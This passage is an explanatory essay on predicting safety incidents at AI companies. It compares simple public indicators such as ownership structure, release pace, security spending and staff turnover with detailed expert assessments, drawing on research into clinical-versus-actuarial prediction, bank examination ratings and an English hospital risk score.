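# Predicting safety incidents at AI projects: simple observable indicators versus detailed assessment

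## What is being predicted, and from what

Predicting incidents at organizations that build or run AI systems means estimating how likely each organization is to have an event in which its systems cause harm. Other industries do this routinely. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) list epidemiology, aviation, cybersecurity and shipping among the fields that forecast incidents. They call the analysis of AI incidents "nascent" and say that researchers have mostly looked for general patterns in past events and traced their causes. A forecast for an AI company could draw on a few facts anyone can look up, or on a long study by experts. No study has settled which of these predicts better.

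An insurer that writes liability policies for AI companies may have to rank nine of them by their chance of a serious incident next year. In one afternoon, an underwriter can find out who controls each company, how many models it released in the past twelve months, something about its security spending, and how many senior people have left. With six months and a budget, the underwriter can hire specialists to test the models, read internal safety documents and interview staff. A regulator deciding where to send a few inspectors has the same problem, as does an engineer choosing among three job offers, though the engineer won't have six months to decide. The longer assessment costs more, and if it begins in January, half of the year being predicted is over by the time it is finished.

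The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, scores nine companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) on the American grade-point scale, where an A is worth 4. In July 2026 Anthropic came first with 2.66 and Mistral last with 0.33. The index grades safety practices and doesn't forecast incidents, so an underwriter who used it as a forecast would be assuming that better practices mean fewer incidents. The ranking also changes by subject. Meta is fourth overall, but its D- for current harms is below the C- given to Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which both rank lower overall. An insurer who will pay next year's claims might well care more about the current-harms grade than the overall score.

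### Projects, incidents and indicators

An AI project is an organization, or a part of one with its own management, that develops an AI system or puts one to use. The forecasts discussed here cover one project over one year. Assigning an incident to a project takes some care because several organizations can be involved with the same model. For example, a laboratory trains a model, a software firm builds a customer-service product on it, and a bank puts the product on its website. If the product then gives a customer ruinous advice, all three are connected to the harm in some way. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study that compares 1,901 AI incidents with what companies disclose about their risks, follows the EU's AI Act in separating providers from deployers and counts an incident against any organization that provided or deployed the system. This convention is workable but occasionally gives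 odd results. For example, the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, lists both Meta and the hackers who exploited one of its systems as deployers.

Under this convention, a company whose model is built into thousands of other firms' products will have incidents counted against it from uses it never sees. An organization's exposure is how much opportunity it has for incidents, which can come from its users, its releases or the number of tasks its AI agents run. Because of differences in exposure, a careless company with few customers can easily have fewer recorded incidents than a careful company with a billion.

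A safety incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or nearly does. Databases and laws define incidents differently. A "serious incident" under the AI Act requires actual harm, while the AI Incident Database also includes near misses. An indicator that predicts one kind of event may not predict another.

A simple indicator is a feature of an organization that an outsider can record quickly and at low cost, without inside access. A detailed assessment is a judgment of the organization's safety by experts who study its documents, systems or staff at length. A company's promises are the easiest feature to record, but they may be poor indicators. The Future of Life Institute found that leaders' reassuring public messages at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverged from the companies' commercial conduct, and it calls stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".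 The four most important indicators discussed below are closer to conduct than to promises.

Structure, meaning who owns and controls the company, may matter because it determines whether anyone has both the power and the motive to stop a profitable release. Release pace may matter because short gaps between releases leave less time for testing, and each release is another chance for something to go wrong. Security spending pays for defences against people who want to steal a model or break into the systems around it. Few private companies publish this figure, so an outsider may have to use a proxy, such as the number of security jobs advertised. Staff turnover removes people who know where a system is weak, and some of them leave because they know about those weaknesses.

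All four describe the organization, not the model. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for looking at the organization. "Normalization of deviance" means people coming to accept warning signs as ordinary because nothing terrible has followed from them so far. The paper identifies mechanisms common to the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and concludes that an organization can comply fully with its safety processes and still produce a catastrophe. If so, an assessor who mainly checks whether the processes exist could miss the danger. But this is not yet evidence for the simple indicators, because studying three disasters does not reveal how many organizations had the same features and no disaster.

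### How much information, and who combines it

The choice between an afternoon and six months mixes two questions that should be kept separate, how much information to gather and how to turn it into a prediction. The psychologists Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describe two ways to make a prediction from any given set of data. A person can weigh the facts in their head, which is holistic judgment, or apply a formula, which is a fixed rule that combines recorded facts and gives the same answer whoever applies it.

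Their earliest example is a very simple formula from 1928. The sociologist Burgess took 21 facts about each of 3,000 Illinois parolees, such as age, type of crime and number of previous offenses, and counted how many of them experts considered favorable or unfavorable to success on parole. This is an equal-weight rule, which puts each indicator on the same scale and adds them up without estimating weights. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) defines a mechanical rule as any step-by-step procedure that a computer could carry out, and an actuarial rule as a mechanical rule based on statistics of past cases. Because a mechanical rule doesn't need a long record of past incidents, an underwriter could write one for AI companies today.

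A formula can also use inputs that require expert judgment. Grove and Meehl describe a scale that Wittman published in 1941 for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Raters scored its 30 items from the patient's social history and a psychiatric examination. Some items were nearly objective, such as how long the psychosis had lasted, while others were highly interpretive judgments of character. The scale combined all of these ratings arithmetically, using fixed weights.

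*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) includes a simulation of competing AI providers in which a simple formula calculates each provider's probability of an incident from a few quantities. One multiplier is 1 minus 1.5 times the share of the provider's portfolio that goes to safety, so a provider that devotes a fifth of its portfolio to safety has a multiplier of 0.7. A larger market share raises the probability because it represents greater exposure. Each major or critical incident in the last 15 rounds adds two percentage points, up to a maximum of ten, and the result always stays between 2% and 50%. These numbers are assumptions and are not evidence of how real companies behave, but they show that a formula of this kind needs few inputs.

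By contrast, the *AI Safety Index* uses detailed evidence and relies mainly on reviewers' judgment to combine it. Staff at the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence on 37 indicators from public material and a company survey. Seven reviewers then used this evidence to grade each company in six domains, applying what the institute calls "discretionary weights". The final scores are averages of their grades.

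| | A formula combines the information | People combine the information |
|---|---|---|
| Little information | The incident probability in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, from safety investment, market share and past incidents | A job applicant reads about departures and releases for an afternoon and forms an impression |
| Much information | A hypothetical rule that scores all 37 indicators of the *AI Safety Index* on one scale and adds them up | The reviewers of the Future of Life Institute, who weigh the evidence as they see fit |

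Most arguments about simple indicators and detailed assessments compare the top left of this table with the bottom right, which differ in both the evidence used and how it is weighed. If the reviewers' grades predicted incidents better than a tally of four indicators, we couldn't tell whether the extra evidence or the reviewers' skill in weighing it was responsible. Grove and Meehl faced the same difficulty when they collected 136 studies, in which formulas nearly always did as well as human judges or better. They included only studies in which the person had at least as much information as the formula, so better information could explain a win for the person but not for the formula. To separate the two explanations for AI companies, somebody would also have to fill the bottom-left cell by applying a fixed rule to the same evidence that the reviewers read.

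### Scoring a prediction

Predictions from every cell are scored the same way. In a hypothetical group of 100 AI projects, an underwriter flags 15 as dangerous at the start of the year, and 10 of the 100 have an incident during the year.

| | Incident | No incident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 81 | 85 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of all projects that have an incident, here 10%. Precision is the share of flagged projects that have an incident, here 6 of 15, or 40%. Recall is the share of projects with an incident that the underwriter flagged, here 6 of 10, or 60%. Accuracy is the share of all projects that the underwriter classified correctly, here 87% (6 flagged and 81 not flagged).

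A colleague who predicts "no incident" for all 100 projects without looking at any of them is right 90 times. This colleague is more accurate than the underwriter but finds none of the ten projects that had incidents.

*The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes a similar case from 1884. John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of an experiment in forecasting tornadoes, in which 96.6% of his 2,803 forecasts were correct. Within two months, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have scored 98.2%, since tornadoes occurred on only 51 of the 2,803 occasions. Finley's forecasts still showed skill that the accuracy score did not measure. He predicted a tornado 100 times and was right 28 times, whereas random guessing would have been right about twice.

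Gilbert proposed subtracting the hits that a forecaster could expect by chance. In the same year, the philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed another measure, recall minus the share of harmless cases that the forecaster wrongly flagged. In the invented table, the underwriter scores 60% minus 10%, or 0.5. The lazy colleague scores zero, as does anyone who flags all 100 projects. Finley scored 0.52 on the same measure.

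No single measure suits every user, because false alarms and missed incidents matter to them differently. A regulator with plenty of inspectors might prefer to flag 30 projects and catch 8 of the 10, accepting a precision of only 27%. An engineer choosing between three offers loses little by turning down a company that would have been fine. The insurer needs probabilities more than flags. If an incident costs $10 million and the insurer knows only the base rate, it expects $1 million a year in claims from each project. With the flags, it expects $4 million from a flagged project and about $470,000 from any other. That difference is valuable to an insurer, even at an accuracy of 87%.

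The last measure, added predictive value, is how much a source of information improves a prediction beyond what was already known. Suppose the underwriter's 15 flags came from simple indicators, and the insurer then pays for a detailed assessment of all 100 projects. If the assessors flag exactly the same 15, the assessment has no added predictive value, even though its precision and recall look respectable. Now suppose they study only the 15 and clear 8 of them, one of which later has an incident. Of the 7 projects still flagged, 5 are bad. Precision rises from 40% to 71%, and recall falls from 60% to 50%. If the assessors had cleared 8 at random, precision would have stayed at about 40%, so the improvement comes from their assessment, though it may or may not justify six months of work.

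### Predicting, explaining and preventing

None of these scores depends on why an indicator works. In *Prediction Policy Problems*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) describe a person who sees clouds and must decide whether to take an umbrella, which requires only a good guess about rain. They contrast this with a policymaker who faces a drought and must decide whether to pay for a rain dance, which is worthwhile only if dancing causes rain.

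Pricing a policy and declining a job are both umbrella decisions, which require a good prediction but not knowledge of the cause. Suppose that staff turnover predicts incidents because harsh deadlines both drive people out and cut testing short. The insurer would be right to charge more where turnover is high. A regulator who made resignations harder would not prevent any incidents, because the deadlines would remain. Companies with more users may also have more incidents simply because of that greater exposure. That is enough for an insurer who pays per incident, but the engineer can learn little from it about how carefully a company works.

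A real cause can also be useless for ranking companies if they all share it. Shmueli (2011), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, criticizes the common assumption that a model with high explanatory power must also predict well. Barkett and colleagues maintain that the organizations building AI face the same structural dynamics that preceded earlier technological disasters. That may well be true, and it would be a reason to worry about all nine companies on the underwriter's list, but it would not help rank them.

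## Why simple formulas often predict better than experts

Researchers had been comparing professionals' predictions with those of formulas since the 1920s. About 20 such comparisons existed by 1954, when Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which reviews the evidence and sets out the terms of a fair test. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* restates those terms: the outcome must come from a short list (such as whether or not a prisoner breaks parole), both methods must use the same recorded facts, and the methods must be judged by their average performance over many cases. Meehl thought professionals were indispensable for open-ended questions.

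Group statistics can guide a decision about a single case, though some psychologists of the time doubted that they applied to individuals. Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent from a broken home does not have an 80% chance of reoffending, because he is certain either to reoffend or not to. Grove and Meehl reply with the example of a captive who must play Russian roulette and can choose between two six-chamber revolvers, one with five live rounds and the other with one. He would be foolish not to care which he picked, even though he will play only once. An underwriter who insures one AI company for one year should likewise want to know the odds.

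### What the comparisons found

Burgess's 1928 parole formula, which counted each man's favorable factors, worked well at the extremes. One of the 68 men with at least 16 favorable factors committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

A study that Sarbin published in 1943 is closer to the choice between an afternoon's assessment and a six-month one. It compared college counselors' predictions of incoming students' grades with those of a formula that used only an aptitude test score and the high school record. The counselors had both of those facts, along with an interviewer's notes, the results of interest and personality tests, and an eight-page form covering everything from hobbies to whether the student had a quiet place to study. They then interviewed each student themselves. Even with this additional information, they predicted women's grades only about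 as well as the formula did. For men, the formula explained 8 percentage points more of the variation in grades than the counselors' predictions did.

The 136 studies that Grove and Meehl drew on are more persuasive than any single study. Grove, Zald and colleagues published the full analysis in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000) and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They looked for every study in English since the 1920s that compared at least one human prediction with at least one mechanical prediction of health or human behavior. They excluded studies in which the professionals and the formula made predictions about different people. They also excluded comparisons in which the professionals could skip difficult cases but the formula could not, because this would have made the professionals look more accurate.

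The 136 studies contained 617 comparisons between formulas and professionals, so the researchers used the median difference within each study as its result. They counted a result as a clear win if it was at least as large as the difference between 50% and 60% accuracy. By this standard, formulas won 64 studies, professionals won 8, and 64 were ties. This analysis is the most favorable to formulas, which won 47% of the studies. In other analyses of the same data, that share is as low as 33%.

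Grove and Meehl had hoped that the eight exceptions would reveal a field in which professionals do better, but the eight had nothing obvious in common. Grove and Meehl attributed them to chance and to the extra information that the professionals had in most of the studies. Years of experience and training made little difference. A tie between the two methods is a reason to use the cheaper one. Meehl once estimated that reaching a decision through a hospital case conference cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula.

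Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) reached much the same result in a separate review. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* reports that 52% of the review's 48 comparisons favored statistical methods, 38% were close, and 10% favored professional judgment. Using a formula improved accuracy by 13% on average.

Hiring and university admissions are perhaps a better guide to AI companies than psychiatry is, because judges in those fields look at a varied file and predict performance over the following years. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) combined 25 samples from 17 studies. It reports correlations between prediction and outcome, where 0 means the predictions are useless for ranking people and 1 means they are perfect.

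| Predicted outcome | Formula | Holistic judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grade point average | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic success, such as finishing the degree | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The experts in these studies knew the jobs and organizations in question, and many had more information than the formula used. However, weights that researchers fit to one group of applicants partly reflect chance features of that group, so they predict less accurately for the next one. When Kuncel and colleagues made the strictest correction for this, the formula's advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes, but the experts did not outperform the formula on any outcome.

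In medical diagnosis, *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) concludes that doctors and rules probably differ because they set different thresholds for calling a patient ill, so some of the apparent difference may not reflect skill. A doctor with a low threshold misses fewer cases but raises more false alarms. The regulator and the engineer would also make this trade-off differently.

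### Why people lose

To predict from several facts, a person has to decide how much weight to give each one and then apply the same weights to every case. People are bad at applying weights consistently. Suppose an assessor rates an AI company just after reading a news story about resignations, and lets staff turnover dominate the rating. Later that week she rates a second company whose file is identical, but she has spent the morning with its impressive head of security and hardly thinks about turnover. Her two ratings differ for reasons unrelated to next year's incidents, and this kind of variation can only make her predictions worse on average. A formula avoids it because it always gives identical files the same score.

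Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, measured how much accuracy experts lose by being inconsistent. Working from personality-test profiles, 29 clinical psychologists had each rated how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a formula that predicted the psychologist's own ratings from the 11 scores in the profile. The formula used no information about the patients' actual diagnoses, so it captured only how that psychologist usually weighed the scores, without the day-to-day variation.

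The models predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologists did, with an average correlation of 0.31 compared with 0.28. Of the 29 psychologists, 25 were less accurate than their own model. The result mostly held when Goldberg built each model from about 86 profiles and tested it on the remaining 775, where the model was more accurate than the psychologist 72% of the time. Grove and Meehl later overstated the result by writing that the models outperformed every psychologist, which happened in only one of the seven groups of patients.

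Goldberg also used an equation that splits a judge's accuracy into two parts:

accuracy of the judge = G × E × S + C × √(1 − E²) × √(1 − S²)

E is the correlation between the outcome and the best weighted sum of the facts. S is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the model of the judge, and it would be 1 for someone who applied the same weights every time. G is the correlation between the predictions of the best weighted sum and those of the model of the judge, so it is high when the judge's usual weights are good. C measures insight that no weighted sum can capture, and it is positive if the judge tends to depart from their usual weights in the right direction when the best weighted sum gets the outcome wrong.

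The model of the judge has an S of 1 and no C, so its accuracy is G × E. For the average psychologist, G was 0.68, E was 0.46, S was 0.77 and C was 0.08. Inconsistency therefore lowered the psychologists' accuracy by 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.23, or about 0.07. Insight that the formula lacked raised it by a little under 0.05, which was not enough to make up for the inconsistency. Kuncel and colleagues report that in other research on such judgments, this extra insight is typically zero or very small. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann reviewed studies like Goldberg's and found that models of judges look even better after a correction for measurement error.

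The second reason is almost purely arithmetic. Suppose 20 AI projects have the same values on every recorded indicator, and 4 of them have an incident. The Brier score, a common measure of probability forecasts, is the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened, counting an incident as 1 and no incident as 0. Lower scores are better. Forecasting a 20% chance for all 20 projects scores (4 × 0.8² + 16 × 0.2²) ÷ 20, or 0.16, while forecasting 10% scores 0.17 and 50% scores 0.25. No single forecast for the group scores better than the group's own incident rate, so a person can do better only by finding differences between the projects that the indicators don't record.

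*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* concludes from this argument that statistical rules win "almost by definition" once everyone agrees to score predictions by their average. That seems right, but the proof uses the group's true rate, which a forecaster only knows afterward. An insurance company can estimate that rate from thousands of earlier policies, but there aren't thousands of earlier AI companies to estimate it from.

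### Equal weights

When a formula has no long record behind it, how its weights are chosen matters surprisingly little. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), by Dawes, describes a comparison he and his colleague Corrigan made using five data sets. They compared human judges, models of those judges, formulas with random weights, and formulas that weighted every fact equally. For the random formulas, they drew 10,000 sets of weights for each data set and fixed only the direction of each weight, so that a better test score, for instance, always counted in a student's favor. The table gives the correlations with the real outcome. The last column is for weights that researchers fitted to some of the cases and then tested on others.

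| What was predicted | Average judge | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades, judges in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Graduate students' grades, judges in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Professors' later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
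| Values assigned to ellipses in an experiment | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

Equal weights beat the average judge every time. Even random weights did at least as well as the judges, which suggests that the judges contributed mostly by knowing whether each fact should raise or lower the prediction. Fitted weights were clearly better than equal ones only for the psychiatric patients, where there were 861 cases for 11 test scores. The two studies of grades had 90 students and ten facts about each. Dawes's rule of thumb is that fitted weights need 15 to 20 cases per indicator to beat equal weights on new cases. Fitting weights for four indicators would therefore require 60 to 80 AI companies with known outcomes, and the *AI Safety Index* covers nine.

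Weights matter so little because different weighted sums of the same facts tend to produce similar rankings. If two facts are unrelated, a score that counts the first double has a correlation of 0.80 with a score that counts the second double. The correlation is higher if the facts tend to rise and fall together.

The equal-weight score for a company with four indicators is

score = (z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄) ÷ 4

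where each z is the company's value minus the average value, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the companies are spread around the average. The sign is reversed for indicators where a high value means less risk. In the example below, all three companies and all the numbers are invented. The z for each indicator is in parentheses, and a higher one always means more risk.

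| | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside bodies that can block a release | 2 (−1.22) | 0 (1.22) | 1 (0) |
| Models released in the past year | 4 (−0.84) | 6 (−0.56) | 20 (1.40) |
| Security jobs as a share of all jobs advertised | 9% (−1.22) | 3% (1.22) | 6% (0) |
| Share of senior staff who left in the past year | 20% (1.22) | 15% (0) | 10% (−1.22) |
| Equal-weight score | −0.52 | 0.47 | 0.05 |

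The companies released 10 models on average, with a standard deviation of about 7.1, so Company C's 20 releases give it a z-score of (20 − 10) ÷ 7.1, or 1.40. Company B gets the highest risk score, mainly because nobody outside the company can stop its releases and it hires few security staff.

Dawes warns that skipping the conversion to a common scale would be nonsensical. If the underwriter skipped it and added the number of releases to the percentage of departures, then subtracted the other two rows, the totals would be 13, 18 and 23. Company C would look the most dangerous, largely because release counts vary over a wide range.

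The example also shows when the choice of weights matters. If the underwriter counts release pace double and divides by five, Company C moves to 0.32 and Company B drops to 0.27, so the order at the top changes. Dawes notes that weights are unimportant as long as the indicators aren't negatively correlated, but in this invented group the company with the most departures is the best of the three on everything else. An underwriter who found this pattern among real AI companies could not assume that equal weights were good enough.

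The insurer also needs a probability, and a score of 0.47 is not one. Working out whether Company B has a 10% or a 40% chance of an incident requires data on past outcomes.

### Broken legs and fast feedback

The best-known objection comes from Meehl's own book. A sociologist's formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the movies this Friday. The sociologist then learns that the professor has broken his leg and is immobilized in a hip cast, so no sensible person would keep the 84% estimate. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are too rare to be worth including, but there are many different rare facts, and together they might affect a good number of cases.

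Grove and Meehl accept the broken-leg example but doubt that it generalizes. If professionals were usually right when they overruled the formula, they would beat it overall, because the two methods agree on the remaining cases. The studies show that they don't. A broken leg is also easy to verify, and its effect on a person's plans is obvious. Most of the special circumstances that a parole board or an admissions committee notices are much harder to establish, and their effect on the outcome is uncertain.

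This reply is incomplete, as Grove and Meehl point out, because a formula can be more accurate overall even if experts are usually right to overrule it when they know some decisive fact. Suppose a formula and a team of assessors each sort 100 AI companies into dangerous and safe, and they disagree about 20. In 5 of the 20, the assessors overrule the formula because of a decisive fact, and they are right 4 times. In the other 15, they weigh the ordinary facts differently from the formula, and they are right 5 times. Overall, the assessors are right 9 times and the formula 11 times, so a study would report that the formula was more accurate. But a team that followed the formula except in the first 5 cases would have been right 14 times. Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two kinds of disagreement, and they suggest that professionals overrule a formula only when the case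 for doing so is very clear.

For AI companies, a clear case for overriding the formula would be a company that withdraws its only product in January. Its score may be terrible, but it will have no customers for an incident to affect. An assessor's feeling that the new security chief is unusually capable is far too weak a reason to override the formula, even if it turns out to be correct.

People also find it hard to accept a formula's visible mistakes. Dawes describes a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor that stopped using Goldberg's formula for telling psychosis from neurosis because it made obvious errors. Neither Dawes nor Goldberg knew of any judge who did better at that task.

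Quick, regular feedback seems to help people learn to predict well, so another objection is that the experts in these studies rarely found out how their predictions had turned out. By far the most accurate people in Dawes's table were the participants in the ellipse experiment, who had to work out a value from an ellipse's size, shape and shade and learned the right answer after every attempt. They reached a correlation of 0.84, but equal weights reached 0.97 on the same task, even though the true rule was not a simple sum. In another of Goldberg's studies, judges received immediate feedback on 861 psychiatric profiles and still did much worse than a simple equal-weight formula. Grove and Meehl interpret the evidence as showing that feedback brings the weaker judges closer to the good ones without making the good ones more accurate than the formula.

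Assessors of AI companies have little opportunity to learn this way. An assessor who rates nine companies a year learns only nine outcomes, and would need more than 95 years to see as many cases as Goldberg's judges did.

### What experts are for

Dawes stresses that experts are still needed to decide which facts to record and whether each one makes the outcome more or less likely. He thinks people are good at this and bad only at combining the facts.

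His best evidence is a 1972 study by Einhorn. Expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, which was then usually fatal, and all of these patients later died. The doctors recorded separate features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. These ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, and some of the correlations ran in the wrong direction. But when Einhorn combined the separate features in a formula, it did predict survival. The doctors had recorded useful information that their overall ratings did not reflect.

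The same division of labor can settle an argument where there are no outcomes to learn from. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to switch to a hollow-point bullet, and civil liberties groups objected that it caused far worse injuries. Each side brought its own ballistics experts. The researchers Hammond and Adelman got the policymakers to name three criteria: stopping an attacker, not injuring people more than necessary, and not endangering bystanders. The ballistics experts then rated every available bullet on each criterion separately. Since the policymakers couldn't agree on weights, Hammond and Adelman used equal ones. The winning bullet was better than the police's existing ammunition on all three criteria, and the city council adopted it. The weights probably mattered little, since all but eight bullets were plainly worse than some other one.

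### What carries over to AI companies

Most of these studies are about individual people. Libby (1976), which Dawes also describes, is about firms and is the closest to the underwriter's problem. Libby gave 43 bank loan officers the financial ratios they had asked for on 60 firms and told them that half of the firms had gone bankrupt within three years. The officers classified 74% correctly on average. Sorting the firms by the ratio of assets to liabilities alone would have classified 80% correctly, and only 9 officers did better than that.

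This is encouraging for predicting incidents from a few public facts, but bankruptcy is an unusually favorable case. A firm whose debts exceed its assets is already nearly bankrupt, while no known fact about an AI company comes as close to being an incident. Half of the firms also went bankrupt, so Libby's officers did not have to find a few bad cases among many good ones.

The evidence more strongly suggests a narrower conclusion, that whoever runs a detailed assessment of AI companies should combine the findings with a fixed rule. This is because the experts and formulas in these studies usually had the same core facts and differed in how they combined them. The Future of Life Institute's seven reviewers combine findings by judgment, but they may lose less accuracy than a lone expert would, because averaging their grades partly cancels out their individual inconsistencies. When Goldberg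 averaged the judgments of all 29 of his psychologists, the correlation rose from 0.28 to 0.35. A model of the averaged judgments did no better, at 0.33, and equal weights on the same data reached 0.34. If AI assessments behave similarly, a large enough panel and a simple tally would predict about equally well, and the tally would be far easier to repeat every quarter.

These results don't show that four indicators are better than 37. In most of the 136 studies, the formula had fewer facts than the professional. When the formula still predicted better, the professional had gained no net benefit from the extra facts, but a formula that included them might have done better still. The biopsy study suggests that it sometimes would. Counting features on a slide takes years of training, and no readily available public fact could have replaced those counts. An AI assessor who tests whether a model's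 safeguards hold, or who reads how a company handled its last security breach, may be producing the same kind of information.

How long a formula stays accurate is also uncertain. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* points out that statistical rules quickly lose accuracy as the population changes, and that medical risk scores can stay in use for decades although they become ineffective within years. Grove and Meehl reply that a changing world misleads experts too, since their intuitions also come from past cases. Kuncel and colleagues add that a formula holds up well unless the effect of some indicator reverses, which they say no study has observed. But their evidence comes from jobs such as management, where the skills that matter have barely changed in decades. AI companies change much faster, and a reversal is easy to imagine. If companies moved from a few large releases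 a year to many small, well-tested updates, a high release count could become a sign of caution, but an equal-weight rule would still count it as a danger until somebody noticed the change.

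## Inspections against external indicators in banks, hospitals and workplaces

Assessing banks, hospitals and factories is closer to the underwriter's problem than assessing parolees or students. Regulators send experts to inspect these organizations, and they also hold routine figures that can be used to score them without a visit. Researchers have tested both kinds of evidence, with very different results. Among American banks, a formula did better than examiners' ratings once the ratings were more than about six months old. Among English hospitals, a score based on routine figures separated good from poor performers no better than chance.

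### Bank examinations and their shelf life

An American bank examiner visits a bank, studies its finances, management and internal controls, and grades it from 1 (strong) to 5 (unsatisfactory) on capital, asset quality, management, earnings and liquidity (CAMEL). The bank also gets an overall grade from 1 (basically sound in every respect) to 5 (extremely likely to fail soon). The examiner sees confidential information that is not in the bank's public accounts.

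*A CAMEL Rating's Shelf Life* (Cole and Gunther, 1995) compared these ratings with a formula that requires no visit. The formula uses seven figures from the accounts every bank files each quarter, each as a percentage of the bank's assets. More equity capital, net income and investment securities should make a bank less likely to fail. The risk should rise with loans at least 90 days overdue, loans that have stopped accruing interest, foreclosed real estate and large certificates of deposit, which customers can withdraw quickly.

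Cole and Gunther fitted the weights to accounts from the end of 1985 and to the failures that followed between April 1986 and March 1988. They then applied the formula to accounts from the end of 1987 to predict which banks would fail between April 1988 and March 1990, so they tested it on failures they had not used to fit it. They could obtain CAMEL ratings for 9,880 banks, of which 244 failed, a base rate of about 2.5%.

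They ranked the banks from worst to best by each method and counted how many of the failed banks were in the worst tenth. The overall grade has only five values, so they broke ties with the average of the five separate grades. Picking a tenth of the banks at random would catch 10% of the failures.

| Ratings included, by date of the financial data | Banks | Failures caught by CAMEL ratings | Failures caught by the formula |
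|---|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 1987 | 2,254 | 89% | 87% |
| Last two quarters of 1987 | 4,529 | 88% | 87% |
| Last three quarters of 1987 | 6,358 | 78% | 85% |
| All of 1987 | 7,872 | 73% | 86% |
| All ratings, however old | 9,880 | 74% | 88% |
| Only ratings from 1986 or earlier | 2,008 | 59% | 95% |

The two methods were practically tied when the examiners' ratings were fresh. The examiners fell behind once the comparison included ratings from three quarters earlier, and they missed about four in ten failures among banks that nobody had examined since 1986. In the full sample, each method's worst tenth contained 988 banks. About 215 of the banks flagged by the formula failed, a precision of 22%, compared with about 181 of those flagged by the examiners, or 18%. Most banks flagged by either method survived, which is hard to avoid when only one bank in 40 fails.

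The table compares different banks with newer and older ratings, rather than the same banks over time. Regulators visit troubled banks more often, so a bank with an old rating may be one that examiners had considered safe, and its failure would have surprised them more than most. But the formula flagged 95% of the failures among banks with old ratings, so those failures were not unusually hard to predict from the banks' accounts.

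The comparison may be unfair to the examiners. CAMEL ratings summarize a bank's condition and were not designed to forecast failure. When a bank gets a 5, regulators step in to save it, and if they succeed, the rating looks like a false alarm. The formula also depends on the examiners' work. During a visit, they make the bank write off bad loans, and these corrections appear in its next accounts. Cole and Gunther think this explains why the formula did so well against fresh ratings. If the visits stopped, the accounts, and therefore the formula, would probably become less reliable.

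Cole and Gunther compared the two methods with each other, which can't show how well they would predict in combination. A rating that predicts less accurately on its own may still improve predictions when added to the other method. They cite research by Jones and King, published in the same year, in which adding information from examinations to capital ratios made it easier to identify banks with a high risk of insolvency. Cole and Gunther conclude that regulators should use formulas alongside visits, for example to decide which banks to visit sooner.

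They also warn that fitting a formula like theirs requires data on 50 to 100 failures. There were enough in the late 1980s, but no year from the mid-1930s to the early 1980s had more than 20, and 1994 had 11. They found similar results for other two-year periods between 1988 and 1992, but left open whether weights from the 1980s would work in later decades.

If assessments of AI companies go out of date as quickly as these ratings did, a six-month assessment will rely partly on stale evidence, because what the specialists collect in January is two quarters old when they deliver their report in July. Nobody has measured whether assessments of AI companies go out of date faster or slower than ratings of banks in a crisis. But an insurer who pays for a long assessment should at least ask for the date of each piece of evidence as well as the date of the report.

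### A risk score for English hospitals

The Care Quality Commission (CQC) inspects health and social care in England. In the mid-2010s it had about 1,400 inspectors for some 30,000 providers, so it wanted to know where to send them. In 2013 it introduced Intelligent Monitoring, a tool that scored hospital trusts (administrative groups of one or more hospitals). Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues (2016) describe and test the tool in *Intelligent Monitoring?*.

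The tool used about 150 indicators, including death rates, waiting times, whistleblowers' reports and the share of staff who had a flu vaccination. The CQC and the consultancy McKinsey chose them after a broad consultation about which ones mattered most. On each indicator a trust got 0 points for no evidence of risk, 1 for risk or 2 for elevated risk. The overall score was

risk score = total points ÷ (2 × number of indicators that apply to the trust)

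This rule weights all indicators equally. A trust with 150 applicable indicators could get at most 300 points, so 21 points would give it a score of 7%, enough to put it in the highest of six risk bands.

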